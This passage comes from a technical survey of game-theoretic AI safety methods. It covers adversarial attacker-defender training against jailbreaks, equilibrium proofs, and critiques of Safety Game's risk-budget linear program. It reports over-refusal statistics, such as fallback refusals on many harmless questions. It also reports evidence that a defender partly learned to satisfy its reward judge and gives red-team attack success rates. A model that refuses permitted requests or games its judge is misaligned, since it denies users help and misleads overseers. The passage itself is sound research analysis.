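| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 → 6.4 | 98.8 → 69.9 | 84.4 → 88.0 |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 → 48.9 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 94.8 → 96.0 |
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2 → 37.2 | 99.2 → 96.9 | 95.6 → 96.3 |
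| Self-RedTeam, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 21.4 | 98.4 → 93.6 | 92.4 → 94.9 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 19.8 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3 → 7.6 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 93.6 → 88.8 |
| MAGIC, Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 14.7 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 90.8 → 93.2 |

The untrained Qwen2.5-7B's score in the first column ranges from 69.6 to 86.4, so the groups must have used different judges or settings. Comparisons within a row are therefore safer than comparisons between rows.

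Every method made its models much safer, and most of the losses on harmless requests are small. The main exception is AdvGame on Llama, whose defender failed to answer 30 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, up from about 1 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "slightly decreased compliance". Paulus and colleagues blame a weak attacker, which they think could not write enough harmless requests that look dangerous. They note that adding ready-made examples is a known remedy, but they left it out to study the game by itself. The same model improved on XSTest, so whether over-refusal appears to rise or fall depends on the test used.

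AdvGame largely preserved general ability. Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 71.8, and its score on the conversational test Arena-Hard rose from 55.5 to 61.3. MAGIC did less well on the larger Qwen model, whose AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 38.1 to 31.0.

The results these groups report for each other's methods should be read with some caution. Paulus and colleagues trained their own Llama version of Self-RedTeam from the public code, and it answered 72.8 per cent of the disguised harmless requests, whereas Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for theirs. Wen and colleagues copied the published Self-RedTeam figures for Llama into their comparison, although those figures were based on a different guard model's judgements.

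The choice of judge also affects how large MAGIC's own improvement looks. Qwen3Guard supplied the rewards in training and then judged the main safety tests. In those tests, the rate of harmful replies to plain requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 25.0 to 1.9 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. In a separate HarmBench test judged by GPT-4o, the rate for apparently unmodified requests fell from 25.6 to 13.4 per cent. The two tests may differ in other ways, but their rates are similar before training and far apart afterwards, as one would expect if the defender had partly learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard. Liu and colleagues answer this worry better, since Self-RedTeam also reduced harmful replies when unrelated judges scored the results.

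### What a learning attacker adds

Reinforcement learning on difficult prompts could produce these gains even if the opponent does not adapt. Each group tested this by training a defender against attacks that did not improve.

For AdvGame on Qwen, freezing the attacker raised the rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent. The untrained model's rate was 69.6 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on the attacker learning. Judging replies in pairs and generating the training text from a running average of the models' weights both mattered more. Using the latest weights instead of the average raised the rate to 49.5 per cent.

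On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks, giving both the same supervised training. Self-play reduced harmful replies from 50.5 to 37.2 per cent, while the share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98.8 to 96.9 per cent.

MAGIC shows the reverse. Its defender gave harmful replies to 12.7 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmful requests when trained against a frozen attacker, and to 19.8 per cent when the attacker kept learning. But training against the learning attacker produced a more useful model, which answered 96.8 per cent of the harmless requests instead of 91.6 and scored 33.2 instead of 23.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Wen and colleagues also trained a defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker, and it answered only half of the disguised harmless requests. That defender apparently trained without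 harmless requests, which could explain the result without game theory.

A learning attacker made the defender safer in AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, and less prone to over-refusal in MAGIC. How it shifts the balance between safety and helpfulness may depend on the rewards and the starting attacker. The clearest benefit is more varied attacks. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86 per cent of its prompts, whereas no tactic exceeded 30 per cent when the defender kept learning. A developer could use an attacker trained against a learning defender to test other systems, including one protected only by a threshold.

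### What the equilibrium results assume

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium of their idealised zero-sum game, the defender is safe against every prompt. They give an unsafe reply a score of −1 and every safe reply, including a refusal, a score of at least zero. If the defender's reply to some prompt scored −1, the attacker could send only that prompt, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. The defender could then do better by refusing everything, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

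This argument works for a defender that always gives the same reply to a prompt. Language models choose replies at random, so for them the argument limits only the average score. If a model gives an unsafe reply, worth −1, to one prompt 40 per cent of the time and a perfect reply, worth 1, the rest of the time, its average score on that prompt is 0.2. The attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt if another one already holds the defender to 0.2 or less, so the equilibrium can survive even though the model fails on that prompt 40 per cent of the time.

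Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter definition, the subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback with a score of at least zero is always available, no best reply can have a negative score. The proof is correct, but it does not depend on the attacker. Any defender that gave the highest-scoring reply to every prompt would be equally safe, however it learned to do so.

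The theorem also defines a safe reply as one with a non-negative total reward. In MAGIC, if $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are equal, a harmful reply to a harmless request scores $-r_{\text{harm}}+r_{\text{ref}}=0$ and counts as safe. The guarantee therefore excludes such replies only if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{ref}}$.

Paulus and colleagues show that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium if each player can set the probability of every possible text separately. The penalty for leaving the reference model makes each player's problem strictly concave, so it has only one solution. Their idealised defender gives the best reply to every prompt, which avoids the usual weakness of non-zero-sum equilibria. However, it is also given the original request and told whether it was harmful. As they acknowledge, the real defender receives only the rewritten prompt, so it has to infer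 whether the request was harmful. This difference matters a lot because honest and malicious users can send the same words, and the best reply then depends on the share of these users who are malicious. In these games the researchers choose that share, usually about half, and do not base it on the share among real users.

None of these results shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee convergence to one. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models and treat their alternating updates as an approximation. Such updates can cycle. For example, if two rock-paper-scissors players each respond only to the other's last move, they never settle on a strategy. Averaging over past strategies is a classical remedy, which may partly explain why AdvGame depends so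 heavily on its running average.

Tests on the finished models suggest that they are some way from the theoretical endpoint, at which no prompt would draw a harmful reply:

- AdvGame's attacker, allowed ten attempts per request, still succeeded against its own Qwen defender on 11.3 per cent of HarmBench requests. An attack that uses unreadable text, which AdvGame does not train against, succeeded on 25.3 per cent.
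- One automated attack succeeded against MAGIC's Qwen2.5-7B defender 55 per cent of the time, down from 75 per cent before training. An attack spread over several turns of conversation, with ten strategies per request, succeeded for 85 per cent of requests, down from 95.

Wen and colleagues found that the contest between their attacker and defender gradually stabilised, but this shows only that their attacker stopped finding better prompts. A stronger attacker might still find some.

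### Games for guard models and internal activations

The same idea can improve a filter. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model against a generator that writes examples for it. In the 2025 version of the paper, the generator learns from the examples that the guard model gets wrong, and the guard model then trains on them. The aim is to supply scarce data, namely text in languages other than English and safe text on sensitive subjects, which guard models often flag by mistake. Deng and colleagues report that a much smaller guard model beat the previous best by nearly 10 per cent on English benchmarks and ran 4.5 times as fast. They also prove that their formal version of the game converges to a Nash equilibrium. This use of an opponent fits well with a threshold rule, because the rule depends on accurate risk scores.

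*AGD* (Adversarial Game Defense; Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) places both players inside the model. As the model answers, one player adjusts the activations of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) for helpfulness, and the other adjusts them for harmlessness. The game is variable-sum, so an adjustment can benefit both players. Pan and colleagues report better safety than all the defences they compared it with. However, neither player represents a user, so the game balances two goals without modelling an attack.

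### Opponents that exist only in a formula

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, begin with the difficulty of deciding how much weight helpfulness and safety should have. Their method, RMOD, lets an imaginary opponent choose the weights that make the model look worst. If $V_g(\pi)$ is the expected score on objective $g$, and the weights $w_g$ are non-negative and add up to one, the game is

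$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w}\ \sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For fixed weights, the best $\pi$ is the familiar reweighted reference model. Substituting it back leaves a problem in the weights alone:

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w}\ \log\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_g w_g V_g(y)\right)\right].$$

This problem is convex and has one variable per objective, so gradient descent can solve it while the model generates text. For each block of text, RMOD samples candidate blocks, uses them to solve the problem, and keeps the one with the highest weighted score. Most experiments use 16 candidates of 16 tokens each.

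The four-reply example shows how this differs from a risk budget. Let safety be one minus the extra risk, and ignore the KL penalty. The mixture with the best worst case gives the full answer with safeguards 80 per cent of the time and the unrestricted answer 20 per cent of the time, so helpfulness and safety are both 0.76. Average extra risk is 0.24, more than twice the budget of 0.10. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, RMOD's weights must sum to one, so they can balance the objectives but cannot enforce a limit on either.

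The answer also depends on where each scale starts. If every safety score in the example were 0.5 lower, with the replies themselves unchanged, the best mixture would give the cautious answer seven times in eight and the full answer with safeguards otherwise, and average extra risk would fall to about 0.06. This is awkward for reward models, because their scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Someone still has to decide which helpfulness score is as bad as which safety score, which is much like choosing a weight.

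Son and colleagues tested RMOD on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. GPT-4o scored each reply for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the lower of RMOD's two scores beat the base model's in 59.1 per cent of comparisons, against 57.6 per cent for equal weights. The main tests on this dataset used 1,024 prompts. With that many, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 1.5-point gap is weak evidence that the worst-case weights help. When reward models did the scoring, RMOD's advantage over other methods was larger, at up to 20 per cent. Solving for the weights added less than 4.5 per cent to the running time of similar decoders, but those decoders already take about three times as long as best-of-N.

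The two players in the Consensus Game (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) cooperate. The game addresses a different problem, which is that a language model may give an answer it would call wrong if asked to check it. The generator receives a secret instruction to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the instruction. Both score 1 if the guess is right, so they gain by agreeing on which answers are correct.

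Agreement between the players does not guarantee a correct answer. Asked where Barack Obama was born, they could reach an equilibrium in which both treat "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect. Jacob and colleagues therefore penalise each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities. The players repeatedly adjust their strategies to each other's average past play, and those averages provably approach a type of equilibrium weaker than a Nash equilibrium. The players only rank a fixed list of answers, so thousands of rounds take little compute and the model needs no training. On several question-answering benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method beat models with 65 and 540 billion parameters.

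A similar procedure could reconcile a model's willingness to give a reply with its judgement of whether that reply is harmful. It would not help when the willingness and the judgement are wrong in the same way, because the penalty keeps both players close to their original error. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh's *Safety Game* likewise uses a short list of candidates and a formal opponent, so it can compute an exact solution for every prompt.

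## The case for solving a linear program for each prompt

LARA and Conformal Arbitrage keep risk within a limit on average over many prompts. One dangerous prompt can therefore use up the allowance that many harmless ones left unused. Safety Game gives each prompt its own risk budget and solves a small optimisation problem to decide how to use it. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh released a first version in October 2025, and a heavily revised one appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

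Separate budgets have a cost, because they give up the extra helpfulness that LARA gains by sharing one budget across all prompts.

### Scoring replies with yes/no questions

The system starts with a list of candidates. In a multiple-choice test these are the answer options, and for an open question the model writes several replies. The system adds a fallback reply, such as "I cannot provide a response to that request." The model then answers the two yes/no questions, on helpfulness and on harm, about every candidate. If $p_i(\text{yes})$ and $p_i(\text{no})$ are the probabilities that the model's next word is "yes" or "no" when asked about harm, the risk score is

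$$s_i=\log\frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes})+p_i(\text{no})}.$$

Dividing by the sum removes the probability the model gave to other words. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.10, the normalised probability of "yes" is 0.75 and the score is $-0.29$. A score of zero means certainty that the reply is harmful, and lower scores mean less risk. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is calculated the same way from the other question.

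Subtracting the fallback's scores, $h_0$ and $s_0$, from each candidate's scores gives the candidate's helpfulness gain $M_i$ and extra risk $\Delta_i$. Because the scores are logarithms, extra risk is the logarithm of the ratio between the two replies' unsafe probabilities. For example, a reply with an unsafe probability of 0.06 has an extra risk of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, over a fallback with an unsafe probability of 0.02.

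Scoring ten candidates and a fallback takes 22 short queries, which require far more computation than the optimisation. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call the method black-box because it does not use the model's weights, but the queries require word probabilities, which a text-only interface doesn't provide. A firm with such an interface could take its risk scores from a separate guard model, which the method also allows.

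### Why two candidates are enough

With $\pi_i$ as the weight on candidate $i$, the system solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \pi_i M_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\pi_i\Delta_i\le T,\quad \sum_i\pi_i=1,\quad \pi_i\ge 0.$$

The fallback scores zero on both scales, so it meets any budget of zero or more. The problem therefore has a solution whenever the fallback is on the list, and that solution never scores lower on helpfulness than the fallback.

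In the four-reply example, with a budget of 0.10, the solution gives equal weight to the cautious answer and the full answer with safeguards. Average risk is exactly 0.10 and average helpfulness is 0.55, compared with 0.4 for the threshold rule. No mixture within the budget does better. With a penalty of 3 units of helpfulness per unit of risk, no reply in the example has a penalised score above 0.25. A mixture's average helpfulness is its average penalised score plus 3 times its average risk, so within the budget it is at most $0.25+3\times 0.10=0.55$.

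An optimal solution never needs more than two candidates. Suppose three have positive weight. The system can shift weight among them while keeping the total at one and the average risk unchanged, because three weights under two constraints have one degree of freedom. Helpfulness changes at a constant rate as the weight shifts, so the system can shift it in whichever direction does not reduce helpfulness until one of the weights reaches zero. Repeating this step leaves at most two candidates. With ten candidates and a fallback there are only 55 pairs, so a program could check them all instead of using a solver.

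The budget limits the average risk over the mixture, so the system has to draw its reply at random from the mixture for the limit to hold. But the pseudocode in the 2025 version returns the candidate with the highest weight, and the ICML version still describes the selection as deterministic. In the four-reply example, a budget of 0.12 puts 70 per cent of the weight on the full answer with safeguards. The deterministic system would send that answer every time, at a risk of 0.15. With a budget of 0.40, it would always send the unrestricted answer, at a risk of 0.60.

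A deterministic system that must keep its one reply within the budget can do no better than the threshold rule. On any single prompt, the linear program can beat a threshold set at the same budget only by sometimes sending a reply that the threshold would reject.

### A game with two branches

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh derive the linear program from a game between the language model and a user whose intentions are hidden. The game starts with a chance event that determines the user's intent. With probability $1/(\beta+1)$, the intent is harmless and the model's payoff is the helpfulness gain of its reply. With probability $\beta/(\beta+1)$, the intent is hostile or unclear and the model is penalised for risk above the budget. The model has to use the same mixture in both cases because it cannot distinguish between them.

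Multiplying the expected payoff by $\beta+1$, which does not affect the best choice, gives

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{0\le\mu\le\beta}\ \sum_i\pi_iM_i-\mu\Big(\sum_i\pi_i\Delta_i-T\Big).$$

This is the earlier game over a price, except that the price $\mu$ cannot rise above $\beta$. The model therefore maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_iM_i-\beta\,\max\Big(\sum_i\pi_i\Delta_i-T,\ 0\Big),$$

which has the same form as the fixed penalty that Pandit and colleagues use in training. It gives the same answer as the linear program as long as $\beta$ is at least as large as the correct multiplier. In the four-reply example the multiplier is 3, so the experiments' usual setting of $\beta=10$ would be high enough. With $\beta=2$ the model would exceed the budget and always give the full answer with safeguards.

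The minimisation is thus the ordinary Lagrangian penalty with an upper limit on the multiplier, and it does not add an adversary. The user in Safety Game never chooses a prompt or reacts to a reply.

The branch probabilities do not describe users either. Raising $\beta$ from 10 to 100 raises the probability of the hostile branch from 91 to 99 per cent, but the best mixture in the four-reply example stays the same. In the earlier model of honest and malicious senders, the same rise in the malicious share $q$ would make answering much harder to justify. The 2025 version also describes the price as the language model's own safety control, but if the model did control the price, it would set it to zero and avoid every penalty.

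The ICML version attributes two design choices to the game: measuring scores relative to the fallback, and limiting the risk of the whole mixture instead of each candidate. Measuring helpfulness relative to the fallback doesn't change the solution, because the weights add up to one and subtracting $h_0$ from every score therefore lowers every mixture's total by the same amount. The guarantee of a minimum level of helpfulness comes from including the fallback in the list of candidates.

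Measuring risk from the fallback moves the limit on $s_i$ from $T$ to $T+s_0$. With $T=1$, a single reply may be up to 2.7 times as likely to be unsafe as the fallback. If the model gives its own refusal an unsafe probability of 0.02, the cut-off for a single reply is 0.05. If it misjudges a harmless refusal and gives it 0.30, the cut-off rises to 0.82, so one bad score can remove most of the protection on a prompt.

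The most important choice is therefore the limit on the whole mixture. This limit is a good reason to consider the method, but justifying it doesn't require a game, since Dai and colleagues had already limited average cost in Safe RLHF.

### Adaptation safety

The better argument for the game comes from research on poker. Programs for large games compute a complete strategy in advance, called a blueprint, and refine it during play for the position they reach. The simplest kind of refinement assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far, which an opponent who has deviated from it can exploit. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) describes refinements that never make the strategy more exploitable than the blueprint. Learning systems face the same danger. In *Safe Test-Time Reinforcement learning for Imperfect Information Games*, algorithms that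 reach an equilibrium when they train on a whole game produced highly exploitable strategies when they refined only part of it during play.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to players who adapt to an opponent's weaknesses. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against the opponent's best response than an equilibrium strategy would. A method has adaptation safety if the new strategy is never more exploitable than the blueprint. In the paper's example, a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities $1/4$, $1/2$ and $1/4$, and meets an opponent who always picks scissors. Switching to $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/4$ raises the player's average payoff from $-1/4$ to $1/4$. Both strategies have the same average payoff against a best response, so the switch is safe even if the opponent was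 only pretending to be predictable.

An assistant that adapts to what a user seems to want faces a similar problem, because a malicious user can pretend to be harmless. Safety Game treats the fallback as the blueprint, the mixture as the refinement and the budget as the limit on exploitability. The method is attractive to firms because they already know roughly what happens when their systems refuse, and it is meant to improve on refusal while adding no more than a stated amount of risk.

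But the promise matches adaptation safety only when $T$ is zero. A positive budget allows the refined strategy to be riskier than the baseline, which the definition rules out. Keeping $T$ at zero isn't practical, though. If a refusal carried no risk, a budget of zero would allow only risk-free replies, and the system would refuse almost every borderline request.

Ge and colleagues calculate exploitability against the opponent's best response, whereas Safety Game gives each reply a fixed risk score whatever the user does next. A user who gets the cautious answer in the four-reply example can ask again. If each attempt is a new random draw, three out of four such users would see the more detailed answer within two attempts.

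### Averaging logarithms understates risk

The linear program averages the scores $s_i$, which are logarithms of probabilities. If $p_i$ is the unsafe probability of reply $i$ and $p_0$ that of the fallback, the limit is equivalent to

$$\prod_i p_i^{\pi_i}\ \le\ e^{T}p_0.$$

The left side is a weighted geometric mean. The chance of sending an unsafe reply is the weighted arithmetic mean, $\sum_i\pi_ip_i$, which is never smaller and can be much larger. For an even mixture of two replies with unsafe probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.03, but the system would send an unsafe reply about 45 per cent of the time.

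Making the safer reply safer makes this problem worse. Suppose the limit on the geometric mean is 0.03 and the safer reply's unsafe probability falls from 0.001 to one in a million. The linear program can then put 75 per cent of the weight on the dangerous reply instead of 50, which raises the true chance of harm to about 68 per cent. A system that returns the candidate with the most weight would then send the dangerous reply every time. A limit on ordinary probabilities would keep the dangerous reply to about 3 per cent of the weight in either case.

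The remedy is easy because the system has already computed the probabilities. Replacing $s_i$ with $p_i$ in the constraint gives a linear program of the same size. The logarithm keeps single replies in the same order, so it causes problems only when the system mixes replies, but mixing is the method's main advantage over a threshold.

Helpfulness is measured on the same relative scale, so a rise in the probability of "yes" from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as a rise from 0.45 to 0.90. The program can therefore treat a nearly useless reply as a large improvement on the fallback.

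### Score errors and the edge of the budget

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh accept that a model's judgement of its own replies is unreliable, and prove a theorem about how much stricter the budget should be as a result. Let $\tilde s_i$ be the estimated risk score and $s_i$ the true one, and suppose that they differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every candidate and for the fallback. Then

$$\sum_i\pi_i\tilde\Delta_i\le T-2\varepsilon\quad\text{implies}\quad\sum_i\pi_i\Delta_i\le T.$$

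The error counts twice because extra risk is the difference between two scores, both of which may be wrong. Averaging over the mixture cannot increase the largest error, which completes the proof. If the bound on the errors holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the conclusion.

In the four-reply example, errors of up to 0.02 would require lowering the budget from 0.10 to 0.06. The best mixture would then give the cautious answer nine times in ten, and helpfulness would fall from 0.55 to 0.43. Errors of 0.05 would use up the whole budget, and the system would always refuse.

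On the scale that Safety Game uses, errors can easily be larger than that. A model that rates a reply's unsafe probability at 0.01 when it should be 0.03 is off by 1.1, so the budget has to fall by 2.2, which is more than the whole budget of 1 in the experiments. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest estimating $\varepsilon$ by repeating or rewording the questions, or from human judgements. Repeating a question reveals only inconsistency, because a model that consistently fails to detect a certain danger will give the same wrong score each time. The theorem is correct but gives little assurance until someone has measured the errors against human labels. It also limits only the average logarithm, so the true chance of harm can still be much higher.

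Small errors also matter because the solution usually lies at the edge of the budget. If the most helpful candidate is over budget, every optimal mixture uses the whole budget, since otherwise the system could improve it by shifting weight towards that candidate. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh add that tiny changes in the scores can then switch the solution from one mixture to another, or put the old mixture over budget. Their formal statement is too strong because it allows an arbitrarily small change to reverse a fixed lead in helpfulness, when a change of 0.001 in the scores can't overturn a lead of 0.1.

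The effect of a small change in the budget depends on how the system picks its reply. In the four-reply example, lowering the budget from 0.101 to 0.099 moves only two percentage points of weight from the safeguarded answer to the cautious one. A system that draws its reply at random according to the weights would behave almost as before, but one that always returns the reply with the most weight would switch from the safeguarded answer to the cautious one.

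The proposed cure for this sensitivity is a smooth penalty. If $R$ is the mixture's average extra risk, the sigmoid variant subtracts

$$\frac{\beta}{1+e^{-\kappa(R-T)}}$$

from helpfulness, where $\kappa$ controls how steeply the penalty rises. (The minimax form has a price $\mu$ in place of $\beta$. But this penalty is always positive, so the minimising price is always $\beta$ and the opponent has no real choice to make.) With $\beta=10$ and $\kappa=30$, the penalty is about 0.5 when risk is 0.1 below the budget, 5 at the budget and 9.5 when risk is 0.1 above it.

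This discourages mixtures right at the limit, but it has two serious disadvantages. The budget is no longer a firm limit, so a reply with a large enough lead in helpfulness can exceed it. The sigmoid penalty also levels off at 10, so it hardly distinguishes moderate from extreme risk among replies over the budget. A reply 5 units over gets almost the same penalty as one 0.1 over, although its unsafe probability is more than 100 times as high. The problem is also no longer a linear program, although two candidates are still enough because the penalty depends only on average risk.

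### Results on four benchmarks

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested five open models on four benchmarks:

- HHH has 221 multiple-choice questions about being helpful, honest and harmless.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each model wrote ten short answers per question, and a selected answer counted as correct if its wording was closer to the correct reference answers than to the incorrect ones. The test used 662 of the 817 questions.
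- SafetyBench has 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety.
- SORRY-Bench supplies 440 unsafe requests with 16 ready-made replies each, and people had labelled which replies gave harmful help.

The competitors were six ways of ranking the same candidates, including the Consensus Game. Each cell below gives Safety Game's result, followed by the best competitor's. The first three columns show accuracy in per cent, and the last shows the fulfilment rate, for which lower is safer.

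| Model | HHH | TruthfulQA | SafetyBench | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.9 / 72.9 | 50.4 / 50.1 | 54.8 / 45.7 | 0.051 / 0.272 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.2 / 75.1 | 50.9 / 51.1 | 54.4 / 49.4 | 0.142 / 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9 / 65.6 | 50.3 / 47.8 | 56.1 / 52.5 | 0.167 / 0.304 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.3 / 65.2 | 51.4 / 46.6 | 39.0 / 44.6 | 0.415 / 0.220 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.5 / 71.5 | 54.7 / 52.1 | 60.1 / 57.4 | 0.223 / 0.009 |

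Safety Game was best or tied for best in 14 of the 20 settings, a good record against six competitors, but most of these results did not come from the linear program. The 2025 version, which already reported the first three benchmarks, gives the sigmoid penalty as the default, with a budget of 1, and mentions no exception for the main results. Those accuracies therefore come without a firm limit on risk. The SORRY-Bench results first appeared in the ICML version, which presents the linear program as the form to deploy.

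At least one figure does not fit this description. In a direct comparison of the two variants on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.2-1B, the linear program scored 51.36 per cent and the sigmoid 43.66. The main result of 51.4 matches the linear program's score. With the sigmoid, Safety Game would have come last among the seven methods, and its record would have been 13 out of 20.

The TruthfulQA results also show how the linear program can gain accuracy by refusing. It returned the fallback on 38 per cent of questions with Llama-3.2-1B and 17 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B, while the sigmoid never did. The questions are mostly about popular myths and are safe to answer, so refusing this many is over-refusal. Some of the higher score may reflect how a word-matching test scores refusals.

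The size of the budget hardly mattered on this benchmark. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh ran the sigmoid with budgets from 0.1 to 100. A budget of 100 has no practical effect because no realistic risk ratio comes near $e^{100}$. The system then picks the reply with the highest helpfulness score. The best budget gained seven questions out of 662 over that baseline on the smaller model and three on the larger. Changing $\beta$ from 1 to 100 made even less difference.

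In a summary for general readers, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute the method's improvement to how it chooses among answers, citing a separate test in which every method used the same risk scores. On TruthfulQA, the scores seem to explain the improvement better. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 49.55 per cent with no effective limit on risk, ahead of the best competitor's 47.8. The helpfulness score is based on a question about whether the answer is factually correct, which is almost exactly what the benchmark tests.

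HHH is too small to separate most of the methods. Safety Game tied for first on two models and led on a third, but its only statistically clear difference from the strongest competitor was a loss on Llama-3.2-1B. Scores from a separate reward model, trained on 19 qualities including helpfulness and safety, were somewhat more favourable to Safety Game. By those scores, the sigmoid variant's answers were the closest to the reference answers, and fewer of them were very poor.

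SafetyBench provides the strongest statistical evidence. On four of the five models, Safety Game beat all six competitors by margins that are very unlikely to be due to chance. With GPT-OSS-20B, for example, it correctly answered 2,250 questions that the best competitor got wrong, and got 1,938 wrong that the best competitor answered correctly. The gains over the best competitor range from 2.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the paper describes the gains as 9 to 15 points.

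It is unclear how Safety Game produced these results. In the 2025 version, the printed safety question is whether the answer is safe and ethical. The ICML version changes this to whether the answer is harmful and unethical, which reverses the meaning of "yes", yet the detailed SafetyBench results are identical in both. Perhaps the first wording was a misprint, or the code reversed the probabilities. If neither is true, the limit applied to safety instead of risk. The ICML version appears to be the latest, and no code or public reviews that could settle the matter seem to be available.

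SORRY-Bench is the most relevant of the four because its candidates include full replies that give real harmful help. On the three Llama models with at least 7 billion parameters, Safety Game's fulfilment rate was 45 to 81 per cent lower than the best competitor's, and human labels support this result.

The method failed on Llama-3.2-1B, where it selected harmful help on about 42 per cent of requests. The model also did clearly worse than the best competitor on HHH and SafetyBench. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh blame poor calibration in very small models, which is plausible because the optimiser relies on the model's ability to recognise harmful replies.

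That explanation does not fit GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of the five models. Picking the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability led to harmful help on only 0.9 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 22.3 per cent under Safety Game. The paper's defence is that the safer method chose curt refusals, while Safety Game's safe replies explained more and offered more alternatives. A judge model gave Safety Game's safe replies an average quality score of 1.64 on a scale from 1 to 3, against 0.95 for the safer method's. But an average below 1 is impossible on that scale, so missing or invalid ratings must have counted as zero, and the true gap may be smaller. Even if the gap is as large as reported, better-written refusals do little to make up for the increase in harmful help.

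## Which risk should be limited: the average, the tail or every reply

Safety Game limits average risk separately for each prompt. Safe RLHF and conformal risk control limit the average over all prompts together, as do Chittepu and colleagues when they calibrate LARA's multiplier. A developer can instead limit the average risk of the worst few per cent of replies, or the risk of every reply. The choice can matter a great deal even with the same scores and budget.

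Suppose a system receives the borderline prompt from the four-reply example and a harmless prompt whose answer has an extra risk of 0.02. If it sends the full answer with safeguards to the borderline prompt, at a risk of 0.15, the average risk is 0.085. That meets a budget of 0.10, although one of the two replies exceeds it. With seven such harmless prompts instead of one, the system could send the unrestricted answer to the borderline prompt, at a risk of 0.60, and still meet the budget with an average of 0.0925.

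The table below shows the most helpful choice for the borderline prompt under each kind of limit, assuming that the two prompts are equally common, that the system always answers the harmless one, and that it may choose at random.

| What may not exceed 0.10 | Replies to the borderline prompt | Average helpfulness gain |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk over both prompts | Full answer with safeguards 14 times in 15, otherwise the unrestricted answer | 0.72 |
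| Average risk for each prompt | Cautious answer and full answer with safeguards equally often | 0.55 |
| Average risk of the worst quarter of replies | Cautious answer three times in four, otherwise the full answer with safeguards | 0.475 |
| Risk of every reply | Cautious answer every time | 0.40 |

### Safe replies that offset unsafe ones

When a limit applies to the average cost, safe replies can offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In the paper's example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe.

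Harmless replies can offset harmful ones more easily with learned costs than with probabilities, because learned costs have no lower bound. A harmless reply with a cost of −10 offsets twice as much harm as one with a cost of −5. A model can therefore meet a limit on average cost by making its harmless replies needlessly cautious while still giving harmful ones, which leaves it both unsafe and prone to over-refusal.

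Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, penalises $\mathbb{E}[\max(c,0)]$, where $c$ is the cost of a reply. A safe reply adds nothing to this average, so it can't offset an unsafe one. When the limit is zero, Pandit and colleagues' fixed penalty is $\max(\mathbb{E}[c],0)$, which takes the average first and so lets safe replies offset unsafe ones. In the example, RePO's measure is 2.5 and Pandit and colleagues' is zero.

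A model can meet a limit on average cost even when many of its replies exceed that limit. In experiments on Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, well below its limit of zero, but 23 per cent of its replies had a positive cost. With RePO, that share was 9 per cent. RePO was also more helpful, with an average reward 0.16 above the starting model's, while Safe RLHF's was 1.20 below.

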